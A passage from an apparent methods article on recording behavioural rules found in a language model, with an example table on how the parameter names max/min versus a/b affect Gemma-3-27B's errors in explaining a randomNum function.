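An overseer who inherits a rule needs enough information to judge which of these predictions it supports. To test invariance, she needs a definition of the factor precise enough to show which edits change it, and a definition of the outcome that another grader could apply. To judge whether the edits isolated a cause, she needs the response count for each edit, including those that had no effect. To predict behavior in a new setting, she needs to know which backgrounds investigators varied, which inputs they sampled and which exceptions they found. She also needs a list of what nobody tested, so that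 she does not mistake a lack of evidence for a known limit.

The model version and settings belong in the record because a change to either can make the rule out of date. The record should also state in advance what would trigger a new test. For the parameter-name rule, it might look like this:

| Entry | Parameter-name rule |
|---|---|
| Factor | Whether the two parameter names together suggest the limits of a range. `max`/`min` and `upper`/`lower` do; `a`/`b` and `multiplier`/`offset` do not; other pairs are undecided |
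| Outcome | The response misstates the range of `randomNum`, as judged by a second model answering a fixed yes-or-no question |
| Inputs sampled | A request to explain one 50-line animation script |
| Edits tried (errors in 30 responses) | `max`/`min` 26, `upper`/`lower` 17, `range`/`offset` 6, `a`/`min` 5, `multiplier`/`offset` 3, `max`/`offset` 2, `a`/`b` 1 |
| Backgrounds varied, with `max`/`min` kept | Script removed 28, comment added 22, request to find bugs 13 |
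| Known exceptions | The request to find bugs lowers the rate; the comment may do so, or the difference may be chance |
| Not tested | Other functions, programming languages and system prompts; new names in any altered background |
| Model and settings | Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned version, non-thinking mode, temperature 1.0 |
| Retest if | The model, settings or system prompt change; the rule is needed for other code; or 30 new responses contain 20 or fewer errors with `max`/`min`, or 5 or more with `a`/`b` |

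If the old rates still hold, each of the two counts in the last row has less than a 0.5 percent chance of occurring, so false alarms should be rare.

This record supports predictions about the same script and about the effect of renaming its parameters. A firm that wants to use the rule on its own code should start with the "not tested" row and repeat the comparison on several of its own functions, under the system prompt it plans to use.
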